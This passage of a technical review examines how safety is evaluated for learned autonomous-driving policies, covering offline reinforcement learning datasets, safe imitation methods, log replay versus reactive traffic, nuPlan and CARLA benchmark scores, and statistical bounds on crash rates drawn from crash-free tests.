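These results provide little evidence about whether a policy can learn safety from people, because the researchers' rules blocked unsafe lane changes and a SUMO controller handled acceleration and kept the distance to the car ahead. The policy used the recordings of human drivers to learn when a lane change is worthwhile.

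### Training on random driving

Data from bad drivers can be more useful than data from good ones if the algorithm also receives a reward. In *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022) trained a highway policy on about 500,000 samples from a car that acted at random in the SUMO simulator. In 80 test scenarios with 10 to 80 other vehicles, the policy caused no collisions, stayed on the road, and drove faster on average than four other agents at every traffic density. One of those agents was a standard car-following model, and two had also learned from random data.

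The team then varied the share of training samples that ended in a crash or off the road. They trained five policies for each share and tested them in a scenario with 50 other vehicles. Policies trained without any such samples crashed after 5 s because they had no examples of collisions to learn from. All the other policies avoided collisions, but those trained on too many such samples drove too cautiously. Policies performed best when about 30 percent of all samples ended this way, roughly 26 percent in collisions and 4 percent off the road. Staying on the road was easier to learn and needed fewer examples.

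One scenario isn't enough to recommend 30 percent in general. But the result at zero percent points to a problem with using highD for offline reinforcement learning. Its drivers hardly ever crash, so a policy can't learn from their data alone how bad a crash is. Kalweit and colleagues avoided the problem by blocking unsafe lane changes with their own rules.

Random data worked only because the car chose high-level targets at random. Every second it picked a target speed, a target position across the road, and the time it would take to reach each of them. A conventional program then turned these choices into a smooth trajectory. When Mirchevska and colleagues instead let the car choose random throttle and steering values every 0.2 s, most runs ended in a violation before the car had picked up speed. A policy trained on those data never learned to drive without failing. "Random data" can therefore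 mean very different datasets, so researchers have to explain which actions were random.

### How benchmarks grade their datasets

Researchers need fixed datasets to compare offline algorithms. D4RL, a widely used collection from 2020, grades its datasets by the policy that produced them. A fully trained policy produces expert data, a half-trained one medium data, and an untrained one random data. In *AD4RL*, Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) criticise D4RL's driving tasks because they involve only acceleration, without lane changes, and contain no real drivers.

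AD4RL has 19 datasets of about a million transitions each, covering three situations: a highway, a road that loses a lane, and a road with slow cars to overtake. The "final", "medium" and "random" data come from one agent at different stages of training. Two other types mix the final data in equal parts with medium or random data. The "human-like" data come from hand-written models of car following and lane changing. Only the highway also has real trajectories, which come from US-101, one of the NGSIM sites. Lee and colleagues corrected errors in these trajectories before using them.

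They trained seven algorithms on every dataset and tested the resulting policies in simulation. The table gives the average highway scores for behaviour cloning and the best of the other six algorithms.

| Training data | Behaviour cloning | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| US-101 drivers | 1,202 | 1,502 |
| Final | 1,566 | 1,563 |
| Final and medium | 1,543 | 1,615 |
| Medium | 1,393 | 1,423 |
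| Final and random | 963 | 1,570 |
| Random | 622 | 1,543 |
| Human-like | 981 | 1,245 |

Picking the best of six makes the more complicated algorithms look better than they are, but the pattern is clear. Behaviour cloning is hard to beat when the data come from a well-trained agent. When half or all of the data are random, it does much worse, while the performance of the best algorithm that uses the reward hardly drops. Testing a new offline algorithm only on expert data may therefore show no advantage over behaviour cloning, and testing it only on random data may exaggerate the advantage.

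The grades also don't reliably predict how useful the data will be. In the overtaking task, the algorithms did better on average with medium data than with final data, which came from the fully trained agent. In the task where the road loses a lane, behaviour cloning scored 1,161 with the human-like data and 968 with the final data.

An algorithm can also score the same whatever data it is trained on. EDAC, for example, scored 946.17 on all six overtaking datasets, from final to random, probably because it learned the same behaviour each time. These scores shouldn't count as evidence that random data are as good as expert data.

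To compare tasks, Lee and colleagues convert scores as follows:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (final score − random score)

As an invented example, if a random policy scores 200 and the fully trained agent scores 1,600, a policy that scores 1,300 has a normalized score of 0.79. This score measures only reward, which in AD4RL is reduced both by crashes and by following too closely. Two policies with a score of 0.79 could therefore differ greatly in how often they crash, and the published results give no separate collision rate.

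DSRL, a collection for offline safe reinforcement learning, records cost separately from reward, so researchers can grade trajectories by both. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) labels a trajectory "preferred" if its total reward is above the 50 percent mark and its total cost is in the lowest quarter, and "non-preferred" if its reward is above the same mark but its cost is in the top quarter.

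This separates reckless driving from poor driving, which a single score can't do. But the grade is relative to the dataset. If the cost limit is 10 and no trajectory has a cost above 8, a quarter of the trajectories still count as the most costly, although none exceeds the limit. The costs therefore need to be reported with the grade.

### Learning from examples of what to avoid

In practice, large driving datasets come without a cost label for each moment, and labelling every moment would be very expensive. It is easier to collect a few clearly bad examples, such as accidents or cars running red lights. Offline safe imitation learning methods use these examples to identify which parts of a large unlabelled dataset to copy.

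SafeMIL receives 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, which are a mixture of preferred and non-preferred. It receives no rewards or costs. It can't assume that any particular unlabelled trajectory is better than a bad example, because the unlabelled one may be just as bad. It therefore compares groups, which Burnwal and colleagues call bags. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is good, a bag of K of them contains at least one good trajectory with probability

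1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

If a fifth of the trajectories are good, the chance that a bag contains at least one good trajectory is 20 percent for a bag of one, 83 percent for a bag of eight and 97 percent for a bag of 16. If all bad trajectories have about the same cost, one good trajectory makes the bag's average cost lower than that of a bag with only bad trajectories.

A network estimates the cost of each action in each state, and training adjusts it so that bags of bad examples have a higher average cost than unlabelled bags. The policy then learns by behaviour cloning, but each trajectory counts with a weight of

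w = exp(−C / β)

where C is its estimated cost and β determines how strongly cost matters. With β at 4, a trajectory with a cost of 2 has a weight of 0.61 and one with a cost of 10 has a weight of 0.08. The policy learns about seven times as much from the first.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on three simulated robots with speed limits and three navigation tasks, with five seeds each. Plain behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data produced policies with high costs, as expected from copying a mixture. SafeMIL had lower costs than all competing methods in the three speed tasks and one navigation task. In another navigation task, a method that learns from ranked trajectories did better. Across all six tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety performance 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. Larger bags reduced the cost in the swimmer task, up to a point.

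The test was easier than real traffic would be, because the unlabelled data contained only trajectories from the lowest and highest quarters for cost, and most driving on a road falls between them.

The same three researchers address this in their next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), which allows the unlabelled trajectories to have any cost, as long as they all earn a high reward. They point out that an earlier method, SafeDICE, assumes that every trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost.

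OSIL also learns its cost from comparisons, but it compares short pieces of individual trajectories. It trains the network to assign a higher cost to a piece of a bad example than to an unlabelled piece. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because unlabelled driving can be bad too, but they should be right on average. OSIL also trains the network to represent moments from the same trajectory similarly.

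The method then estimates Q_c(s, a), the total cost that will follow from an action, and trains the policy to solve

minimise −E[log π(a|s)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ b

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action. Without the constraint, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning. Burnwal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's reward that falls as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour. Since the recorded trajectories all earn a high reward, staying close to them substitutes for knowing the reward. A Lagrange multiplier balances imitation against the cost.

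SafeMIL can only give an unsafe trajectory less weight, whereas OSIL can copy most of the trajectory and choose a different action where the recorded one would lead to danger later. OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method, averaged over speed-limited robots and navigation tasks with five seeds.

Driving is the motivating example in both papers, but neither set of results comes from a driving task. OSIL's bad examples break constraints by a large margin. Crashes and red-light violations do too, which makes them easy to collect, but they don't show whether a gap of 25 m at 30 m/s is acceptable on a highway, a difficulty that the papers' tests avoid. The answer would depend on how the network treats cases between the extremes and on the value of b, which somebody has to choose. Whoever selects the bad examples also partly decides what counts as safe driving.

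### What a comparison should report

A reader can interpret a violation rate only if the paper explains whose driving the policy learned from. For highD, the paper should state whether the demonstrations came from the recorded drivers or from an agent placed among them. If they came from an agent, the paper should also state what information the agent had about the constraint and which of its runs the researchers discarded.

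A paper that reports the share of demonstrations that break the constraint should also define that share. If 20 percent of trajectories contain a violation, violations might occur in 1 percent of time steps or in 15 percent. For human drivers, the share also depends on which distance rule the researchers apply, so the paper should name the rule.

A paper should report the demonstrations' reward next to the violation share. A policy may drive slowly because it learned from slow drivers or because it inferred a limit that doesn't exist. Comparing its reward with that of its demonstrations helps distinguish the two causes.

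The size of a training set can be hard to judge. Kalweit and colleagues describe highD as 147 hours of recordings, although the recordings last 16.5 hours, and they trained their policy on 20,000 transitions. The number of recording sites also matters, because a hundred trajectories from one stretch of highway contain less variety than a hundred from six sites.

Finally, a comparison needs a policy trained by plain imitation on the same data. Lee and colleagues include one, as do Burnwal and colleagues in their tests of SafeMIL. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive evidence on whether a policy trained with their inferred constraint is better or worse than one trained by imitation.

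Liu and colleagues' main highway comparison also lacks a behaviour cloning policy. Their four algorithms broke the 20 m limit in 19 to 41 percent of runs, although they learned from demonstrations that never broke it. Behaviour cloning might have done worse, because its small mistakes accumulate. But if a cloned policy had broken the limit in, say, 15 percent of runs and collected as much reward, inferring the constraint would have made the driving less safe than copying the expert. This would be one of the easiest experiments to add, because cloning needs no simulator during training.

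## Whether other drivers react, and whether results carry over

Most tests on highD use log replay, in which the other cars follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the ego vehicle, the car the policy controls. The test is exactly repeatable, and the other cars' motion comes from real drivers. But that motion is realistic only while the ego vehicle does roughly what the original driver did.

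### When a replayed car hits the ego vehicle

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a replayed car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. The policy brakes at 4 m/s² for 2 s because a truck ahead is slowing down, then continues at 12 m/s. While it brakes, the gap shrinks from 20 m to 12 m. The replayed car keeps going at 20 m/s, closes the remaining 12 m in another 1.5 s, and hits the ego vehicle at a speed difference of 8 m/s. A human driver who reacted after 1 s and braked just as hard would also have slowed to 12 m/s and would have ended up 12 m behind the ego vehicle.

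In their 2020 tests of a safety layer, Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios with collisions that the ego vehicle had not caused, such as another vehicle hitting it from behind. This exclusion is fair to a policy that brakes for good reason, as in the case above.

However, a rear-end collision can be the ego vehicle's fault. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes at 20 m/s and ends up 10 m in front of a car driving at 28 m/s. The replayed car hits it after 1.25 s. A real driver with a reaction time of 1 s would have 2 m left to lose 8 m/s, which requires braking at 16 m/s², more than ordinary cars can manage. If researchers decide who is at fault from the point of contact alone, their results will omit this dangerous cut-in.

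Krasowski and colleagues don't explain how they classified such cases. Their agents with the safety layer never broke the safe distance, so excluding these cases probably didn't remove any cut-ins by those agents. The agents without the layer did break it, so the rates of 0.8 and 1.3 percent for collisions they caused could be too low. The paper also doesn't report how many scenarios were excluded. The number may not be small, since other vehicles caused collisions in 11.5 percent of runs when Wang and Althoff let a car act at random on highD. For each excluded crash, researchers could calculate how hard the car behind would have had to brake, and count the crash against the policy if no car could have braked that hard.

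Log replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. If the recorded driver behind slowed down to let the original car change lanes, the replayed car slows down at the same moment when the policy is driving. A policy that forces its way in then gets a gap that a real driver might not have left.

### Drivers that follow rules

The simplest remedy is to let a formula drive the other cars. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v, its desired speed v₀ and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

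acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s* is the gap the driver wants. It is the sum of a minimum gap s₀, the distance covered in a time headway T, and a margin that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car is closing in. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

A car is driving at 20 m/s, 20 m behind another, with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s and v₀ = 30 m/s. If the car ahead is also driving at 20 m/s, the follower slows gently, at 0.4 m/s². If the car ahead drops to 18 m/s, the follower brakes at 2.5 m/s². A follower like this would not have hit the ego vehicle in the braking example.

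IDM introduces its own errors. Its drivers react instantly and never look away, so a policy trained among them may learn that it can cut in anywhere because everyone brakes immediately. In nuPlan, which uses IDM for its reactive traffic, these cars also stay on the centre line of their lane and can't swerve. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that IDM's reactions can look unnatural. Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan don't react at all, because its developers considered them too uncooperative to model, as they explain in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

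SUMO, the simulator behind the CommonRoad competition, adds rules for changing lanes, but its drivers still do only what they are programmed to do. Choosing SUMO over recorded traffic can reverse a conclusion. Wang's safety layer helped a policy reach its goal more often on highD but less often in SUMO.

### Drivers that learn from recordings

A network trained on recorded traffic can give way, hesitate or change lanes without hand-written rules. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with such a network. They ran 8-second simulations of difficult scenarios in which Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, drove the ego vehicle.

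| Other vehicles | Collided with the ego vehicle | Collided with each other | Left the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 1.53% | 0.40% | 4.36% |
| IDM | 2.33% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Learned model | 1.45% | 0.44% | 4.79% |

IDM cars collided with the ego vehicle more often than replayed cars did, although they are supposed to react. Peng and colleagues attribute this to IDM responding only to the vehicle ahead, which makes it late to respond to one coming from the side. Both the learned drivers and the recordings look worse than IDM in the other two columns. The recordings show cars colliding with each other in 0.40 percent of cases. Real cars presumably did not collide that often, so part of this is measurement error that the network has learned to reproduce. The network's distribution of times to collision was about four times closer to the recorded one than IDM's was.

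To save computing time, nuPlan-R simulates reactions only for the cars that are closest to the ego vehicle, differ most from it in speed or are crossing its path. The others repeat their recorded movements, so one can still drive into an ego vehicle that stops unexpectedly.

Learned drivers can also make mistakes that a simple rule would prevent. SMART, a traffic model that once ranked first in Waymo's simulation challenge, predicts every vehicle's motion half a second at a time. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a version retrained on nuPlan as more human-like than IDM. But at one intersection simulated for *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several crashed within two seconds. A collision in such traffic may therefore not be due to an error in the planner being tested.

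Changing the traffic can change a planner's score a lot. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests SMART as the planner in several kinds of traffic. It scored 21.5 among cautious drivers, 27.7 among IDM cars, 34.9 among aggressive drivers and 36.2 when SMART also drove the other cars. A planner may do well among copies of itself because they behave as it predicts, so a high score there is weak evidence that it would do well among human drivers.

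### People at the wheel

Researchers can also have people drive in the simulation, as in *CommonRoad-Game*, which uses a consumer steering wheel and pedals. Unlike any model, a person can be surprised by the planner, misunderstand it or try to take advantage of it.

With a person driving one of the cars, the simulation has to run in real time, but planning time varies. The software therefore runs the planner separately from the human's car and matches each new plan to the position the automated car has reached by then. It also gives the planner a prediction of the person's motion that assumes constant speed and steering, so a crash could result from this prediction and not from the planner. The demonstrations use an IDM-based planner and a sampling-based one, so they don't show how a learned policy would perform.

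Testing with human drivers is slow and expensive. Driving once through the 3,000 highD scenarios of CommonRoad-RL, at 40 s each, would take 33 hours per policy. Players may also take risks they would avoid on a highway, because nobody gets hurt in a game. If a later test replays the human's recorded motion from a saved encounter, the new planner is again being tested with log replay.

### Does realistic traffic produce better policies?

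In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) used highD to test whether a policy should train among the most realistic drivers available. They built eight driver models. Three combine a rule for lane changes with a car-following formula (IDM, Gipps or Krauß), three are neural networks trained on the recordings, and two accelerate and steer at random.

They fitted eight models to the first 40 recordings and another eight to the remaining 20. They then used deep Q-learning in the simulator highway-env to train policies in traffic controlled by each model from the first set, with three seeds and 40,000 steps per run. They tested every policy for 100 runs in traffic controlled by each model from the second set, and took its average reward over all eight kinds of traffic as its final result.

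To find out whether realism predicts this result, they let each measure of realism pick the most human-like model and calculated

regret = (best policy's reward − chosen policy's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best policy earns 25, the worst earns 15, and the policy trained on the traffic a measure picks earns 21, the measure's regret is 0.4. A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best training traffic, and 1 means it picked the worst.

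Some simple measures did very well. Choosing the model whose distribution of gaps to the vehicle ahead was closest to that in highD gave a regret of 0.00, and so did averaging the comparison over gap, speed, acceleration and relative speed. Relative speed alone gave 0.45. The Fréchet distance, a popular measure for generative models, gave 0.85 in all seven versions that used principal components to compress the trajectories. With a neural network, the regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 depending on the network's size. Jiang and colleagues also ran the experiment on a robot that takes objects from a person's hand, where averaging over hand-picked features led to choosing the worst model.

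A network trained by behaviour cloning was the most human-like model of highway traffic by the average of the four features, and it also produced the best policy, with a regret of 0.00. Yet its simulated drivers had a crash rate of 63 percent and an off-road rate of 75 percent. IDM drivers almost never crashed, but a policy trained among them earned less reward in IDM traffic than policies trained among five of the other models.

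Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult traffic works like adversarial training, as long as it retains some structure. The random drivers crashed even more often, but training with them worked poorly. Part of the result may come from the test, because five of the eight driver models crash in more than 44 percent of cases, and the average therefore favours policies that have learned to survive among drivers who crash often. The comparison also uses reward rather than collision rates and includes no tests with people. It is decent evidence against choosing training traffic by one realism score, but it does not show that reckless traffic produces the safest policy for a real highway.

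### nuPlan's two modes

nuPlan lets researchers compare log replay and reactive traffic directly. It runs the same 15-second scenarios in two modes, which *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes as identical in scoring and different only in the surrounding traffic. Non-reactive mode is log replay, while in reactive mode IDM drives the other vehicles.

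Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic*, a serious failure such as an at-fault collision sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision. Most papers report the mean score over Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy with PPO for this benchmark and another for the simulator CARLA. Earlier policies for CARLA learned from rewards that added up terms for speed, position and orientation. One of them, Roach, sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward and the next red light was never far off. CaRL's reward at each step is instead

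r = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors are 1 in normal driving and smaller when the car breaks a limit it may sometimes have to break, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run, and T subtracts a little extra. The car gains nothing by waiting because there is only one route to complete.

With small training batches, a policy trained with this simple reward scored 21 in CARLA, compared with 34 for one trained with Roach's reward. With batches four times as large, the simple reward led to a score of 38 and Roach's to a score of 2. Training with the simple reward could therefore use much more data, and CaRL reached 64 after 300 million training samples. On Val14, CaRL scored 91.3 with log replay and 90.6 with reactive traffic.

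CaRL's drop of 0.7 points suggests that it copes with both kinds of traffic, but reactive mode is not more realistic in every respect. Jaeger and colleagues also had the ego vehicle follow the human driver's recorded path, which scored 93.5 with log replay and only 80.3 with reactive traffic, because the share of scenarios without at-fault collisions fell from about 99 to 86 percent. The human's driving is the same in both modes, but in reactive mode the IDM cars leave their recorded paths and the human's car can't respond to them. CaRL's 10-point lead over the human recording in reactive mode is therefore not evidence that it drives better than people.

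### Why 91 and 64 are not on one scale

CaRL's driving score of 64 comes from longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. Each route has 5 to 21 dangerous situations, and background traffic can reach 80 km/h. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. nuPlan's scenarios are mostly everyday traffic, and each lasts 15 s.

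The length of a test alone greatly affects how often a policy finishes without a collision. On Val14, CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in about 97.4 percent of scenarios with log replay. It averages 16.4 km/h in CARLA, so a 1.5 km route takes about five and a half minutes, or 22 stretches of 15 s, the length of a Val14 scenario. If it avoided at-fault collisions in 97.4 percent of those stretches too, it would finish a whole route without one with probability 0.974²², or 56 percent.

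CARLA also differs from nuPlan in counting a crash as the ego vehicle's fault when another car hits it from behind. Jaeger and colleagues report that one of CaRL's two main failures in CARLA is being hit from behind in scenarios where another car runs a red light.

### The best scores of 2026

The table gives Val14 scores for several planners. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the planner in *CoPlanner* with and without a rule-based refinement step. Intent2Drive, which adapts its driving to what passengers want, comes from *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026). The scores for Plan-R1, which was trained by imitation learning and then reinforcement learning, are from a rerun by Zhu and colleagues. The remaining scores are from Jaeger and colleagues.

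| Planner | Log replay | Reactive traffic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPlanner with rule-based refinement | 94.5 | 93.1 | 1.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 0.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | 0.7 |
| Plan-R1 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 1.2 |
| Intent2Drive | 93.0 | 84.1 | 9.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 | 82.7 | 6.9 |
| CoPlanner without refinement | 89.5 | 79.0 | 10.5 |

Intent2Drive beats CaRL by 1.7 points with log replay and loses by 6.5 with reactive traffic, so the ranking depends on whether the other cars respond. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the large drops in imitation planners' scores to training in which the surrounding cars always followed the recording. Rule-based planners may do well because they share assumptions with the test traffic. PDM-Closed, for instance, extends IDM, the model that controls the other cars. Peng and colleagues report that the strengths of learned planners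 show more clearly when learned drivers replace IDM.

These 2026 results did not beat the best ones from 2025. Look's comparison from November 2026 lists Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement at 94.3 and 92.9, almost the same as CoPlanner's 2025 scores. In April 2026, *Mosaic* named GIGAFLOW, a policy trained through self-play, the state of the art among purely learned planners. In October, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) scored 87.1 in reactive traffic, 4.7 points above Diffusion Planner but still below CaRL.

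Scores in the nineties are also weak evidence of how a planner handles unusual situations. On interPlan, which extends nuPlan with 335 modified scenarios that demand more interaction, *ExecDiffuser* scored 38.4 and Diffusion Planner scored 24.7.

Small differences between papers' scores deserve caution. Zhu and colleagues reproduced Plan-R1's published scores to within 0.1 points, but Zhong and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on their own selection of data and got 75.3 in reactive traffic, 7 points less than Jaeger and colleagues did. Zhong and colleagues' table also gives the planner PLUTO the same score in reactive traffic, 76.88, on both Val14 and a much harder set. Jaeger and colleagues measured 89.7 for PLUTO on Val14, so one of the two 76.88 entries is probably a copying error.

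### From Waymo to nuPlan and back

To test whether policies carry over to another dataset, Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained them on Waymo or nuPlan scenarios and tested them on both. They used the MetaDrive simulator with reactive traffic throughout, so only the data changed. The table shows the average cost per scenario for their five algorithms, where crashing or leaving the road has a cost of 2.

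| Algorithm | Waymo to Waymo | nuPlan to nuPlan | Waymo to nuPlan | nuPlan to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 3.26 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.57 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 2.49 | 9.70 | 2.95 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 7.61 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.22 |

On Waymo scenarios, all five policies trained on nuPlan had higher costs than those trained on Waymo. When the policies trained on Waymo were tested on nuPlan, three of the five did worse than those trained on nuPlan, one did about the same, and CPO did better. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that policies learn more from the Waymo data because they are more varied, with 85 vehicles per scenario compared with 52 in nuPlan, and more intersections. This explanation is plausible, but TRPO-PID's cost of 9.70 after transfer shows that training on varied data doesn't guarantee a safe transfer.

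The ranking of the algorithms did not carry over either. On Waymo, TRPO-PID had the lowest cost and OnCRPO the highest, but on nuPlan OnCRPO had the lowest. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.6. With only five algorithms, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it doesn't support choosing an algorithm for one dataset by its cost on another.

The study was mainly designed to test an addition called safety representations. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the next crash or road departure, up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy receives this estimate with its other observations. The addition both lowered cost and raised the success rate in four of ten cases when policies were tested on the dataset they were trained on, but in only two of ten when they were tested on the other dataset. P3O was the most consistent, improving on both measures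 on both datasets when it was tested without transfer.

The clearest benefit of safety representations was resistance to sensor noise. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added noise to the distance readings, the cost of the ordinary CPO policy rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of the version with safety representations stayed below 3. The benefit faded at high noise levels.

### Eight planners on one CARLA benchmark

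Changing the simulator is a harder test than changing the data. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners from the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo communities under one CARLA scoring system, on both whole routes and single dangerous situations cut from routes.

| Planner | Input | Driving score, routes | Driving score, single situations |
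|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL | Exact positions | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite | Exact positions | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Exact positions | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| InterFuser | Cameras and lidar | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | Camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| MTR+MPC | Exact positions | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The two planners developed outside CARLA did badly. Diffusion Planner scored at least 82.7 on nuPlan but 27.6 on the routes. Atasever and colleagues retrained MTR, which won Waymo's 2022 contest for predicting traffic, and added a controller that turns its predictions into driving. MTR completed 89.8 percent of the average route but committed so many infractions that it came last.

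The comparison is somewhat unfair to both Diffusion Planner and MTR. Atasever and colleagues left Diffusion Planner's network unchanged and translated CARLA's maps and vehicles into nuPlan's format, so some failures may come from the translation. But the translation can't have been completely wrong, because the planner scored 90.4 at left turns with traffic lights and 92.0 at roadside hazards, where no other planner got above 46.5. It scored 0.8 when leaving a parking space. MTR's controller did not include all the traffic rules.

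CaRL's good result came from separate networks that Jaeger and colleagues trained for CARLA and nuPlan. Their method carried over between the simulators with small changes, but nobody tested whether a policy trained in one can drive in the other.

Rankings changed even within CARLA. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues on longest6 v2, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73 and CaRL scored 64. Atasever and colleagues, using their own version of the longest6 routes, got 64.0 for PDM-Lite and 67.9 for CaRL. Their newer scoring system may explain the reversal. TF++ scored 90.2 on short routes in one town but 2.5 on longest6, where it completed less than 5 percent of a route on average. A gap that large may indicate a technical fault.

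### From gridworlds and robots to roads

None of these studies compares the same algorithms on simple tasks and on roads to see whether one ranking predicts the other. Keswani and Bhattacharyya come closest, noting that safety representations had worked well with CPO in controlled benchmarks but lowered its success rate on both datasets in their driving tests.

Published results allow a rough check of whether rankings carry over from simulated robots to highway driving, because Liu and colleagues ran the same four algorithms on both. Averaged over the robots, VICRL had the lowest violation rate (21 percent), followed by GACL (28), BC2L (38) and MECL (44). In the highway distance task, the order was the same except that GACL and VICRL swapped places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. In the speed task, the correlation was 0.6. These correlations are weak evidence that rankings carry over,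 because with four algorithms a correlation of at least 0.8 arises by chance one time in six.

A second check compares two algorithms tested in Safety Gym, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. CPO earned much more reward there but exceeded the cost limit far more. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's driving tests, CPO again earned more reward on both datasets. Its cost was about twice the other algorithm's on nuPlan but practically the same on Waymo.

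Limited evidence suggests that algorithm rankings partly carry over from simulated robots to roads, but there are no comparable figures for gridworlds. A proper test would need ten or more algorithms, tuned with equal care on both robot and road tasks and trained with enough seeds to make each ranking reliable. The robot tasks would take little compute. The road tasks would take more, and their results would still depend on how the other cars are controlled.

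## How much a crash-free result proves

Tenbrock, König and colleagues searched the highD recordings for test situations in *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) and found no accidents, no pedestrians crossing the road and no vehicle ahead that braked to a standstill. Kruber and colleagues did find a few cars standing still in stop-and-go traffic. Tenbrock and colleagues may have missed these stops because they left out gentle braking and any manoeuvre that began or ended outside the picture.

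A policy could therefore complete every highD scenario without crashing and never have to react to a car that suddenly stops in its lane. Its crash-free record would still be some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent. It then gets through n episodes without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a crash-free test, set this probability to 5 percent:

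(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate at about 3 percent after 100 crash-free episodes. The true rate may be much lower, but 100 episodes are too few to show that.

For example, 600 episodes of 12 s at 30 m/s cover 360 m each, or 216 km in total. If none ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.5 percent per episode, or one crash per 200 episodes. That is equivalent to one crash every 72 km, or every 40 minutes of driving.

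A single crash in the 600 episodes would raise the bound only from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Although no crashes sounds much better than one, the two results therefore provide almost the same evidence about safety.

For a planner with a verified safety layer, a crash-free test mainly checks the software and the assumptions behind the proof.

### How far all of highD would go

If a policy replaced every driver in highD in turn, it would cover 45,000 km. If it never crashed, the upper bound on its crash rate would be one crash per 15,000 km.

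People crash far less often than that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, publishes crash rates for human drivers on the same kinds of street. These drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one per 430,000 km, and one crash with a serious or fatal injury per 7.7 million km. To show that a policy has injury crashes no more often than they do, researchers would need about 1.3 million km of driving without one, 28 times as much as highD contains. For serious or fatal injury crashes, they would need 23 million km, about 500 times as much as highD contains.

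Those figures come from city streets. Motorways generally have fewer crashes per kilometre, so a motorway test would have to be longer. To take an illustrative figure, if motorway drivers had one injury crash per 10 million km, the test would need 30 million crash-free kilometres.

That the drivers in highD covered 45,000 km without an injury crash is weak evidence that they are good drivers. Drivers who had injury crashes at ten times the rate of Waymo's human benchmark would still have about a one in three chance of doing the same.

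The table uses Waymo's fleet to show how much a crash-free record proves over longer distances. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had no crashes with serious injuries in three of its five areas. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's figures, and all rates are per million miles.

| Area | Million miles driven | Human rate | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
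|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

Waymo's page lists a 100 percent reduction for all three cities. In Los Angeles, the upper bound is far below the human rate, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. In Atlanta, a fleet that crashed as often as people do would have a 15 percent chance of recording no crashes. Austin is borderline, because the rule of three gives an upper bound just below the human rate. A two-sided 95 percent interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7, gives a bound of about 0.18, just above the human rate.

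### Why highD episodes count for less

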